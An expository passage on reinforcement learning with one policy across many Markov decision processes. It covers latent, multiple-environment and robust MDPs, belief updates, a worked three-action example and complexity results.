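# Training one policy across a distribution of Markov decision processes: robustness, adaptation and meta-learning

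## Markov decision processes, policies and memory

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and observes the resulting state. Its policy is the rule that picks the actions. A learning algorithm runs the policy, collects the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward on later runs. The algorithm learns without being given the right action at each step, and an action that brings no immediate reward may still be right because of the states it leads to.

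Textbook theory mostly deals with one environment at a time, but many applications involve a range of them. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a robot chef that works in people's homes. Each kitchen has its own layout and appliances, the pots and spices are hidden in cupboards, and training the robot from scratch in each house would be slow and possibly dangerous. One policy therefore has to work in all the kitchens, and the robot starts in each house with no information about which kitchen it is in. The best such policy depends heavily on what it can remember. The case in which memory gives no advantage is a useful starting point.

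### The model of an environment

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify one by six items:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less;
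- a distribution $\mu$ over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). This is less restrictive because the modeller decides what goes into the state, and a policy doesn't need to remember anything the state already contains. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, a conversational agent's state is the whole transcript so far.

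The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count. It may be infinite if $\gamma$ is below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Kaelbling and colleagues offer a helpful reading of the discount: the infinite discounted sum equals the expected total reward of a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. In a navigation problem where only reaching the goal pays, and pays 1, a route of $d$ steps is worth $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma=0.9$ a five-step route is worth 0.59 and a ten-step route 0.35, so the shortest path is best.

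An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A trial is the period over which the environment stays the same, and it may contain one episode or several. The term "trial" comes from *RL^2* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which draws a new MDP for each trial but only a new starting state for each episode. For the robot chef, an episode might be the cooking of one meal, and a trial might be the whole time it spends in one house. When a meal ends, the robot returns to its starting position but the kitchen stays as it was, so knowing where the salt is still helps the next day.

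### Two classes of policy

In its most general form a policy maps everything that has happened so far to a probability for each action. Write the history as

$$h_t=(s_0,a_0,r_0,\;s_1,a_1,r_1,\;\dots,\;s_t).$$

A history-dependent policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ chooses actions using the history $h_t$. A memoryless policy $\pi_t(a\mid s_t)$, often called a Markov policy, uses only the current state and the time step. It is stationary if it does not depend on the time step. Both history-dependent and memoryless policies can be deterministic, with one action for each input, or randomised.

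Definitions of the history differ in whether they include rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes only states and actions. Leaving out the rewards loses no information when the reward function is known and fixed, because the rewards can be calculated from the states and actions. When the agent does not know the reward function, the rewards it has received may be its only information about that function.

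Every memoryless policy is a history-dependent policy that ignores the past, so the best history-dependent policy is at least as good as the best memoryless one. The only question is whether it is ever strictly better.

### Why a known MDP needs no memory

Memory is never needed to act optimally in a single known MDP. Agarwal and colleagues prove for the discounted, infinite-horizon case that some deterministic stationary policy achieves the highest value possible from every starting state at once, even when compared with policies that randomise or use the full history.

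The argument is short. Suppose the agent was in $s$, took action $a$, collected its reward and landed in $s'$. Whatever it does from now on, it could equally have done had it started in $s'$, and by the Markov property it would have fared just as well. So the best return still available is the optimal value of $s'$, whichever way the agent got there. The best action in $s$ is the one that maximises immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of what comes next:

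$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the past. The same reasoning holds at every later step, so a policy that takes a maximising action in each state is optimal.

The argument also holds with a finite horizon, except that the number of steps left now matters. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent on the last step of its life will generally choose differently from one with a long life ahead, because only the immediate reward counts on the last step. The optimal policy then depends on both the state and the time step, which is why the definition of a memoryless policy includes the time step.

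A discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, a textbook result restated in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026). With infinite sets, one must also check that some action attains the best value. The result also requires the objective to be expected return. If the objective also penalizes variance in the total reward, how much risk to take next depends on the reward earned so far. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers policies based on an augmented state for that objective.

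For a policy that must work in many environments, those conditions matter less than the requirement that the MDP be known. The maximisation uses $P$ and $r$, so two MDPs with the same states and actions can have very different maximising actions. Each kitchen has its own optimal memoryless policy, but a robot that cannot tell which kitchen it is in cannot tell which policy to run.

### Hidden state and belief

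Observing only part of the state can greatly reduce the reward an agent obtains. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan construct an environment with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of the two actions gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other.

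An agent that could tell the states apart would collect $R$ at every step. A deterministic stationary policy always sees the same observation, so it repeats the same action forever, receiving $R$ at most once and $-R$ from then on. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first agent's return is 10 and the second's is at best −8. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss at each step raises the expected return to 0. The gaps between these three returns grow without limit as $R$ grows, so there is no general guarantee that hiding a little information does only a little harm.

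A policy that alternates the two actions does far better here. At worst, it loses $R$ on the first step and gains $R$ on every step after that. Singh and colleagues count keeping track of elapsed time as memory and exclude such policies, so their memoryless class is narrower than the one defined above. Elapsed time is useful in their example because the hidden state can change on a regular schedule, but a robot can't use it to work out which kitchen it is in.

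A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Their motivating example is a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same.

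The robot needs memory, though it does not need to store its whole history. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, no further fact about past actions or observations would improve its estimate of the current state or raise its expected reward. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into the new belief

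$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)} ,$$

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their worked example has four cells in a row, with the goal in cell 3. The agent recognises the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. It starts by giving each of those three a probability of 0.333, then tries to move east. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. After the move, but before the agent observes anything, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, so the probability of cell 3 becomes zero. The other three sum to 0.667, and dividing by that total gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the agent tries east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes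 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, with most of the probability on cell 4.

Beliefs follow a Markov process, so the classical result also holds when the agent treats its belief as the state. The agent can then act on its current belief alone, because that belief already contains the relevant information from the past.

Actions in a POMDP both earn reward and provide information. Stopping to ask for directions gives the robot information but takes time. If it drives on instead, the robot may learn that the corridor is a dead end by crashing. Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish between the two kinds of effect, and an optimal policy weighs them together.

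The hidden part of the state can also be which of several MDPs the agent is in. The MDP does not change during a trial, so the agent's belief about it changes only with new evidence. From here on, "belief" means the probability of each candidate MDP, given the states, actions and rewards so far.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Most current policies of any complexity are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights, which engineers often freeze before deployment. A frozen network that takes in only the current state has one fixed way of behaving, but if it also takes in the history, it can return different actions in the same state as the history grows.

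Duan and colleagues built a policy of this sort from a recurrent network, which updates an internal vector of activations (its hidden state) at every step. The network receives the new state, the previous action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial and resets when a new trial begins. Training changes the weights slowly, whereas the hidden state changes at every step, even during deployment, and holds what the network has learned about its current environment.

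In one of their tests, the agent faces five slot machines, each of which pays 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Each new problem draws these probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. Before the first pull, every machine has an expected payoff of 0.5, so a memoryless policy cannot do better than that on average, whichever machine it favours. Over 100 pulls, random choice collected an average of 49.9 points across 1,000 problems, while the trained network collected 78.7. The difference of nearly 29 points must come from what the network retained about earlier pulls in the same problem.

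More recent work calls this in-context reinforcement learning. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,C_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the context $C_t$, a record of past states, actions and rewards, gains one entry per step. The definition in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) requires the context to carry evidence that the model can use to adapt its later decisions to the task, so extra input alone does not qualify. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a hypothesis that the trained network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm, known or unknown, each time it computes an action.

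Other systems update their weights during deployment, and the same vocabulary covers them. Beck and colleagues point out that one can regard a learning algorithm and the policies it produces as a single history-dependent policy, since the updated weights are a function of the data so far. "One policy" therefore means one rule from histories to actions, which may produce different behaviour in different kitchens. Memory makes this possible but does not guarantee it. Meta-reinforcement learning is the attempt to bring it about by training a system over many MDPs so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

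### A running example

The smallest useful case has two environments, A and B, which are equally likely. There is one state and there are three actions, with these payoffs:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The environment is drawn at random once, before the first step, and stays the same for all $H$ steps. The agent observes the reward of each action it takes, and only these rewards distinguish A from B. The return is the undiscounted sum of the $H$ rewards.

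The example will show exactly when one policy should hedge between the two environments and when it should find out which one it is in, as a function of $H$ and of what the policy can remember.

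## The formal models of one policy facing many MDPs

"Multi-MDP" loosely covers several formal models whose names overlap. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) lists five other names under which earlier papers introduced the model it studies, including hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP and concurrent MDP. Some of those names also refer to slightly different problems, so definitions identify the models more reliably than names do.

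Every model here starts from an environment family, a set of MDPs that share their states $S$ and actions $A$. A member of the family is

$$M_i=(S,A,P_i,r_i,\mu_i),\qquad i\in I,$$

with its own transition probabilities, rewards and distribution over starting states. The index $i$ is the environment identity. In the running example it takes two values, A and B, and only the rewards differ between them. The models disagree about who picks $i$, whether the policy sees it, whether it can change, and what makes one policy better than another.

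### When chance picks the environment

A latent MDP consists of a family and a set of weights, $(\{M_i\}_{i\in I},w)$. At the start of every episode chance picks member $i$ with probability $w_i$, and the agent does not find out which member it got. The weights are a task distribution, meaning a probability distribution over the family. Kwon and colleagues look for the history-dependent policy that maximises the average return

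$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i\in I}w_i\,J_i(\pi),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$ over $H$ steps. Chance draws again for each episode, so a trial is exactly one episode long, and nothing the agent learns about its environment identity helps it in the next. That seems wrong for a robot chef that spends years in one kitchen. The definition still fits if one treats the whole stay as a single long episode in which the robot sometimes returns to its starting position. Theorists also use latent MDPs to model domain randomization, the practice of varying a simulator's parameters between training episodes.

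The multi-model MDP has the same objective but a narrower class of policies. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, define it as a tuple $(\mathcal T,S,A,\mathcal M,p,r,\mu,\lambda)$ of time steps, states, actions, models, transition probabilities and rewards for each model, a starting distribution, and model weights. They allow only deterministic memoryless policies, even though finding the best one is NP-hard. They acknowledge that a history-dependent policy can in principle achieve a higher return, but memoryless policies are easier to compute, analyse and deploy. In their experiments, existing algorithms for history-dependent policies also performed worse than their own memoryless ones.

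If no reward is negative and the family has $M$ members, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best history-dependent policy earns, a bound that Kwon and colleagues state for latent MDPs. Let $V_i^*$ be the oracle return in environment $i$, which is the return available to a policy that knows the environment's identity. No policy can average more than $\sum_i w_iV_i^*$. Consider the environment with the largest term $w_iV_i^*$. Using its optimal memoryless policy in every environment earns at least that term, because the other environments can't contribute a negative return. The largest of $M$ terms is at least $1/M$ of their sum, which gives the bound. The guarantee is half the best return with two environments, but only a thousandth with a thousand.

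In a hidden-parameter MDP (*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, 2013), a parameter $z$ replaces the index. It may be continuous, such as the weight of a robot's load. With one agent, the tuple is $(S,A,Z,P,r,\gamma,H)$, where both $P(s'\mid s,a,z)$ and $r(s,a,z)$ depend on $z\in Z$, and each constant value of $z$ gives an ordinary MDP. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) point out in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that these models assume a prior, a probability distribution over the members before the agent has observed anything. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a two-agent version with an additional function that describes how $z$ may change during an episode, so an agent that has worked out $z$ may later be wrong about it.

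The Bayes-adaptive MDP moves the uncertainty into the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes it as $\langle S',A,P',P'_0,R'\rangle$, where $S'=S\times\Phi$ and each "hyper-state" pairs the physical state with the parameters of the agent's current belief about the transition probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) pairs the physical state with the whole history instead. Either way the result is one large MDP with nothing hidden, so the equation for a known MDP applies to pairs $(s,b)$. When the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, it becomes

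$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big],\qquad P_b=\sum_i b(i)\,P_i ,$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the move to $s'$. A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected return of any history-dependent policy under the given task distribution. The equation is rarely solvable in practice, because there are far too many beliefs to go through.

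### When an adversary may pick it

Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, consider a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients when the doctor cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. Their model, which dates from 2014, is the tuple $(S,A,(\delta_i)_{1\le i\le k})$, where $\delta_i$ gives the transition probabilities in environment $i$. There are no weights. The aim is a single policy with a guarantee in every environment, so the quantity to maximise is

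$$\min_{i\in I}J_i(\pi).$$

In this literature $J_i$ is usually the probability of an event, such as reaching a target state, though *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) applies the same minimum to expected returns. One can also add weights to the model, and Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, call this weighted version the prior semantics and the worst-case version the universal semantics. With weights, a multiple-environment MDP is essentially a latent MDP with a different objective.

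*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) makes fewer assumptions. It defines a tuple $(\mathcal C,S,A,\mathcal M)$, where $\mathcal M$ maps each context $c\in\mathcal C$ to an MDP. Each episode has a new context, which may be chosen at random, by an adversary or in any other way. The context may also be visible. For example, a website's visitors differ in age, gender and device. If there are only a few such categories and they are observable, the site can learn a separate model for each. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) uses a similar tuple for contexts given as side information.

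Hallak and colleagues focus on hidden contexts. They measure regret as the oracle return minus the agent's return, summed over episodes. The site loses some return on each new visitor before it works out which type the visitor is, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the site has already learned everything about its types of visitor.

The robust MDP is the most general of the worst-case models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) defines it as $(S,s_\iota,A,\mathcal P,R)$, where $s_\iota$ is the starting state and $\mathcal P$ is a set of possible transition functions. An adversary, conventionally called nature, picks from this set to minimise the agent's reward. How far nature can reduce the reward depends on whether its choice for one state or action restricts its choices for others.

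If nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others, the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with three unknown probabilities. Action $a$ in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability $x$, action $b$ does so with probability $y$, and $z$ is a probability at state 2. If each can be anything between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. If instead $y$ must equal $2x$, with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.4, the two actions in state 0 are linked but state 2 is still independent of state 0, so the set is $s$-rectangular. If $z$ must also equal $x$, the states are linked too and the set is not rectangular.

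Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute. The minimisation over nature's choices can then go inside the usual equation, one state and action at a time:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

For convex $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty sets, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and computing the worst-case return of a given policy takes polynomial time. For convex $s$-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may have to randomise. Without rectangularity, an optimal policy may need both randomisation and memory, and computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard.

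A multiple-environment MDP is a robust MDP with a finite set of transition functions. In general the set is not rectangular, because fixing the probabilities in one place may fix them everywhere. Ignoring these links allows the easy equation to be used, but it can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. In a ten-step version of the running example without Safe, a policy can try Left once, see from the reward whether it is in A or B, and play the right action from then on. It earns 10 in A and 9 in B, so it guarantees 9. In a rectangular version, nature can set the reward of Left to 0, as in B, and the reward of Right to 0, as in A. No policy can then guarantee more than 0, although no environment in the family gives 0 for both actions.

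Raskin and Sankur object that models assuming independence ignore what the history reveals about the environment. Van der Vegt and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an obstacle's position is unknown. An interval MDP, a rectangular model that gives each transition probability its own range, cannot capture the constraint that an obstacle in one place is not also in another.

The remaining choice is between static uncertainty, where nature chooses once, and dynamic uncertainty, where it can choose again at every step. For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and stationary policies, the worst-case value is the same under both. A multiple-environment MDP is static by definition, and an agent can learn which environment it is in only because the environment stays fixed.

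| Model | Who picks the environment | Is its identity visible? | When can it change? | Policies considered | What they maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MDP | Chance | No | Between episodes | History-dependent | Average return |
| Multi-model MDP | Chance | No | Not during an episode | Deterministic, memoryless | Average return |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Chance | No | Between episodes, or within one in some variants | History-dependent | Expected return |
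| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Chance | No, but the belief is part of the state | Never | History-dependent, through the belief | Expected return |
| Multiple-environment MDP | An adversary, or chance in the weighted version | No | Never | History-dependent, possibly randomised | Lowest success probability, or the average in the weighted version |
| Contextual MDP | Chance, an adversary or any other rule | Either | Between episodes | Adaptive when the context is hidden | Total return over all episodes |
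| Robust MDP | An adversary | No | Never if static, at every step if dynamic | Depends on the uncertainty set | Worst-case return |

### Turning the family into a POMDP

When chance picks the environment, one can merge the whole family into a single POMDP. Van der Vegt and colleagues call the result the union-POMDP. The idea is to put the MDPs side by side and hide which one the agent is in:

- The full state is the pair $(i,s)$, an environment identity and an ordinary state.
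- The process starts in $(i,s)$ with probability $w_i\,\mu_i(s)$.
- Action $a$ leads from $(i,s)$ to $(i,s')$ with probability $P_i(s'\mid s,a)$. It never changes $i$.
- The agent observes $s'$ but not $i$. If the environments differ in their rewards, it also observes the reward.
- The reward is $r_i(s,a)$.

A policy in this POMDP has the same information as a history-dependent policy in the original family. Any policy for one is therefore a policy for the other and has the value $\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)$ in both, so the same policies are optimal.

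In the running example, the POMDP has two full states, one for A and one for B, each with probability 0.5 at the start. If the agent plays Left and receives 1, its belief in A rises to 1. If it plays Safe, it receives 0.6 in either case, and its belief stays at 0.5.

Keeping track of the belief is easier here than in a general POMDP. The general update from Kaelbling and colleagues sums over all the states the agent might have come from. In the merged POMDP the agent can see its ordinary state, and $i$ never changes, so each environment has only one possible predecessor and the sum disappears. Write $R_i(r\mid s,a)$ for the probability of reward $r$ in environment $i$. The update that Kwon and colleagues give is then

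$$b_{t+1}(i)=\frac{b_t(i)\,P_i(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_i(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_j b_t(j)\,P_j(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_j(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)} .$$

In words, the agent multiplies its belief in each environment by how well that environment predicted what just happened, and rescales.

Bordais and Raskin work through a small card game in which a deck has three cards of two types, and the player has to find out which type appears twice. The player starts with a belief of 3/4 that it is type 2. If the first draw is a 2, multiplying each prior probability by the chance of drawing a 2 gives $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$ for type 2 and $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac1{12}$ for type 1, so the belief in type 2 rises to 6/7. If the first draw is a 1, it falls to 3/5.

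Observations reduce the player's uncertainty on average, but a single observation can increase it, as drawing a 1 does. Bordais and Raskin show that any POMDP with a property of this kind can be rewritten as a weighted multiple-environment MDP, though the resulting model is exponentially larger. Multiple-environment MDPs also have a stronger property: once an observation has completely ruled out an environment, that environment stays ruled out for the rest of the trial. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can change, so the agent can lose track of it again.

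### The disagreement about the reduction

Published accounts differ on whether this construction makes every multiple-environment MDP a POMDP. Suilen and colleagues give the construction and list multiple-environment MDPs as a subclass of POMDPs. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues say in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) that the two models are incomparable, because an adversary chooses the environment, which a POMDP cannot express. Raskin and Sankur, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had described the model as a special class of POMDPs in their original paper.

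Much of the disagreement is about what the definition includes. The construction needs a probability for every starting pair $(i,s)$, so it needs the weights $w_i$. A latent MDP includes these weights, but a multiple-environment MDP in its original worst-case form does not. Fixing a prior supplies them, and the reduction then holds without qualification. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating the model as a POMDP when there is a prior and as a partially observable stochastic game when there is an adversary, who makes one hidden move at the start.

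The two versions do not always have the same solutions. An optimal policy for a POMDP never needs to randomise, but an optimal worst-case policy sometimes must. A one-step version of the running example, with only the actions Left and Right, shows this. Always playing Left earns 0 in B, and always playing Right earns 0 in A, so no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. A policy that plays Left with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $q$ in A and $1-q$ in B. The smaller of these is largest at $q=0.5$, so playing each action with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Raskin and Sankur use the same construction, with reaching a target in place of the reward.

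With a prior over the MDPs, a policy does not need to randomise to maximise average return. The average return of a randomised policy is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of them must do as well as the mixture. Randomising can, however, improve the minimum return across MDPs. Left fails in B and Right fails in A, but a policy that chooses between them at random has some chance of success in either MDP.

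Tossing a coin only helps if nature has to commit before the toss. Suilen and colleagues give an example where nature can hold the agent's expected reward down to 55 if it sees the agent's action first, but only to 75 if it doesn't. The coin also matters less when the agent can learn. Over ten steps, playing Left first and then the correct action guarantees a total reward of 9, and tossing a coin for the first action raises the guarantee to 9.5 in expectation. The gain is half a point however long the trial lasts. If nature could switch between A and B at every step, past rewards wouldn't help the agent choose its next action, and the best it could guarantee would be an expected total of 5, by tossing a coin at every step.

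For a class of objectives that includes reaching a target, Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guaranteed value equals the lowest value that any prior produces. In the one-step example with Left and Right, a prior that gives A probability $p$ has value $\max(p,1-p)$. This is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.5, the same value that flipping a coin guarantees. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) builds a similar idea into the model by letting the adversary choose the agent's initial belief over pairs of environment and state.

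The theorem is about values, so solving the problem for the worst prior gives the right value but not necessarily a policy that guarantees it. Under the prior $p=0.5$, for example, always playing Left is optimal, with an average of 0.5, yet it guarantees nothing.

### Identifying the environment from a deck of cards

When the aim is to succeed with probability 1, it does not matter whether a prior or an adversary chooses the environment, provided that the prior gives every environment some weight. An average of success probabilities can only be 1 if all of them are 1. When the average is just below 1, the choice still matters little. If a policy succeeds with average probability 0.999 across 52 equally likely environments, the shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.052, so the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.948 in its worst environment.

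Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to show what success with probability 1 requires. In one, someone has removed a card from a standard deck of 52, and the player must name it. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, but can guess only once. There are 52 environments, one for each missing card. The right policy is to keep sampling until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then name the missing card. This policy never guesses wrong, and although it could in principle go on forever without seeing some card, the probability of that is zero. It therefore wins with probability 1 in every environment, which is called almost-sure winning.

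In the other game, someone has added a duplicate of one card, making 53 cards, and the player must name the duplicated card. Every card can now turn up in every environment, so no draw rules out any environment. The duplicated card is twice as likely to be drawn as any other. If the player names the card drawn most often, the chance of winning approaches 1 as the sample grows, but it never reaches 1 because another card can be the most frequent in any finite sample. This is called limit-sure winning, which means that for every $\varepsilon>0$ some policy wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every environment, though there may be no policy that wins with probability 1.

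A policy can learn which environment it is in by elimination or by counting. If a transition is possible in some environments and impossible in others, observing it rules out the others, and this can identify the environment with certainty after finitely many steps. Counting compares how often transitions occur with their probabilities in each environment. It works even when every environment allows the same transitions, as long as the probabilities differ, but it always leaves some doubt after a finite number of steps.

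An optimal policy can also need unlimited memory to count its observations. Raskin and Sankur construct a pair of environments in which the agent gathers statistics until a random moment and must then choose between two actions. The best policy picks the action that suits the more probable environment, and they prove that no finite-memory policy can match it. Raskin adds that the probability of misidentifying the environment falls exponentially with the number of observations, so a policy with a large finite memory still comes close to optimal.

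### How hard the models are to solve

Computer scientists have mostly studied questions about reaching a target in these models with no time limit, assuming that the agent knows every MDP in the family but not which one it faces. In their terminology, a problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the input size, and PSPACE-complete if it is also among the hardest problems in PSPACE. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for all inputs.

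| Question about reaching a target | Multiple-environment MDP | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy succeed with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to 1? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Is the best success probability above a threshold, within a margin of error? | Decidable, in EXPSPACE or better | Undecidable |

Van der Vegt and colleagues proved the result for probability 1, and Chatterjee and colleagues proved the one for probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues also gave a method for the threshold question that used doubly exponential memory, and Bordais and Raskin have since improved on it. The sources disagree on one entry in the POMDP column. Raskin lists success with probability 1 as undecidable for POMDPs, even when the goal is only to reach a target, but both Chatterjee and colleagues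 and van der Vegt and colleagues classify it as EXPTIME-complete, so Raskin's listing looks like a mistake. The problem does become undecidable for POMDPs with more complicated goals, such as conditions on which states the agent visits infinitely often, but it remains PSPACE-complete for multiple-environment MDPs even then.

Most of the difficulty comes from the number of environments. If that number is fixed, both of the questions about probability 1 can be answered in polynomial time, however many states there are. For almost-sure winning, the agent has to remember which environments it has not yet ruled out. There are $2^n$ such sets for $n$ environments, but the set can only shrink as the agent learns. An algorithm can therefore work through smaller and smaller sets without storing all of them at once. The winning policy may still need exponential memory.

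Bordais and Raskin use a similar recursion for the threshold question. When the belief in some environment is close to zero, their algorithm drops that environment and solves the smaller problem. They prove that shifting a small amount of probability between environments changes the best success probability by no more than that amount, which limits the error from dropping environments. In a general POMDP, the agent can become uncertain again, so no such recursion is available. Even for multiple-environment MDPs, it is not known whether any algorithm can always compare the best success probability with a threshold exactly.

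Finite-horizon latent MDPs are similar. Finding an exactly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, but Kwon and colleagues describe an approximate method whose running time is exponential only in the number of environments. They also show that an agent that has to learn the $M$ environments from experience needs, in the worst case, on the order of $(|S||A|)^M$ episodes to get close to the best policy, even if every environment is deterministic. A polynomial number is enough if the agent has a good initial estimate and the environments behave differently enough to tell apart.

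## How this differs from training on one randomised environment

Engineers who want a robot to cope with varied conditions often train it in a simulator whose settings change at random. The learning problem can differ greatly depending on when the settings change and whether the policy can see them. The running example varies only the timing and visibility of the draw between A and B, keeping the probability of each at one half and the number of steps at ten.

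### The same odds with different timing

Suppose chance draws A or B afresh before every step. Left then pays 1 half the time whatever happened earlier, and so does Right. Finding out that the last step took place in A tells the agent nothing about the next one. Left and Right are each worth 0.5 per step and Safe is worth 0.6, so the best total is 6. In general, a fresh draw at every step turns the whole family into a single ordinary MDP, with transition probabilities and rewards

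$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i w_iP_i(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \bar r(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(s,a).$$

If the designer knows the family and the weights, this MDP is a known one, and a known MDP needs no memory.

If the agent sees the identity before it acts, it plays Left in A and Right in B and earns 10. This is also an ordinary MDP, with the pair $(i,s)$ as its state. It makes no difference whether the identity is redrawn at every step or drawn only once, because the agent needs to know only the current identity.

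Memory becomes useful when the policy isn't told whether it faces A or B and the answer stays the same across steps. Suppose A or B is drawn at random once and kept for all ten steps. A memoryless policy still averages at most 0.6 per step, so the most it can earn is 6, by always playing Safe. A policy that adapts to the rewards it has received can earn 9.5.

Persistence is a matter of degree. Suppose that before each step after the first, chance redraws the environment with probability $\rho$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The environment of the previous step is then still in place with probability $1-\rho/2$, since half of the redraws return the same one. An agent that starts with Left, and afterwards plays whatever would have been right on the previous step, expects to earn

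$$0.5+9\left(1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)=9.5-4.5\rho .$$

This beats Safe as long as $\rho$ is below about 0.78, so in this example the agent gains from adapting even if the environment changes quite often.

Episode boundaries also matter, because many training programs clear the policy's memory whenever an episode ends. If a trial consists of ten one-step episodes in the same environment, with the same rewards and odds as before, the best policy earns 6 over the trial when its memory is cleared between episodes but can earn 9.5 when its memory carries over.

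Carrying memory over is still not enough if the training objective scores each episode separately. In the first episode, Safe has the highest expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5. Safe gives the same reward in A and B, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is in, and Safe is again the best choice for the second episode alone. The same is true of every later episode, so the total for the trial is 6. The policy never stores anything useful in its memory, because exploring would lower the expected reward of one episode and the objective doesn't credit that episode with the later gains.

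| When chance draws the environment | Does the policy see the identity? | What the policy can remember | What training maximises | Best expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | No | Anything | All ten steps | 6 |
| Once, or before every step | Yes | Nothing needed | All ten steps | 10 |
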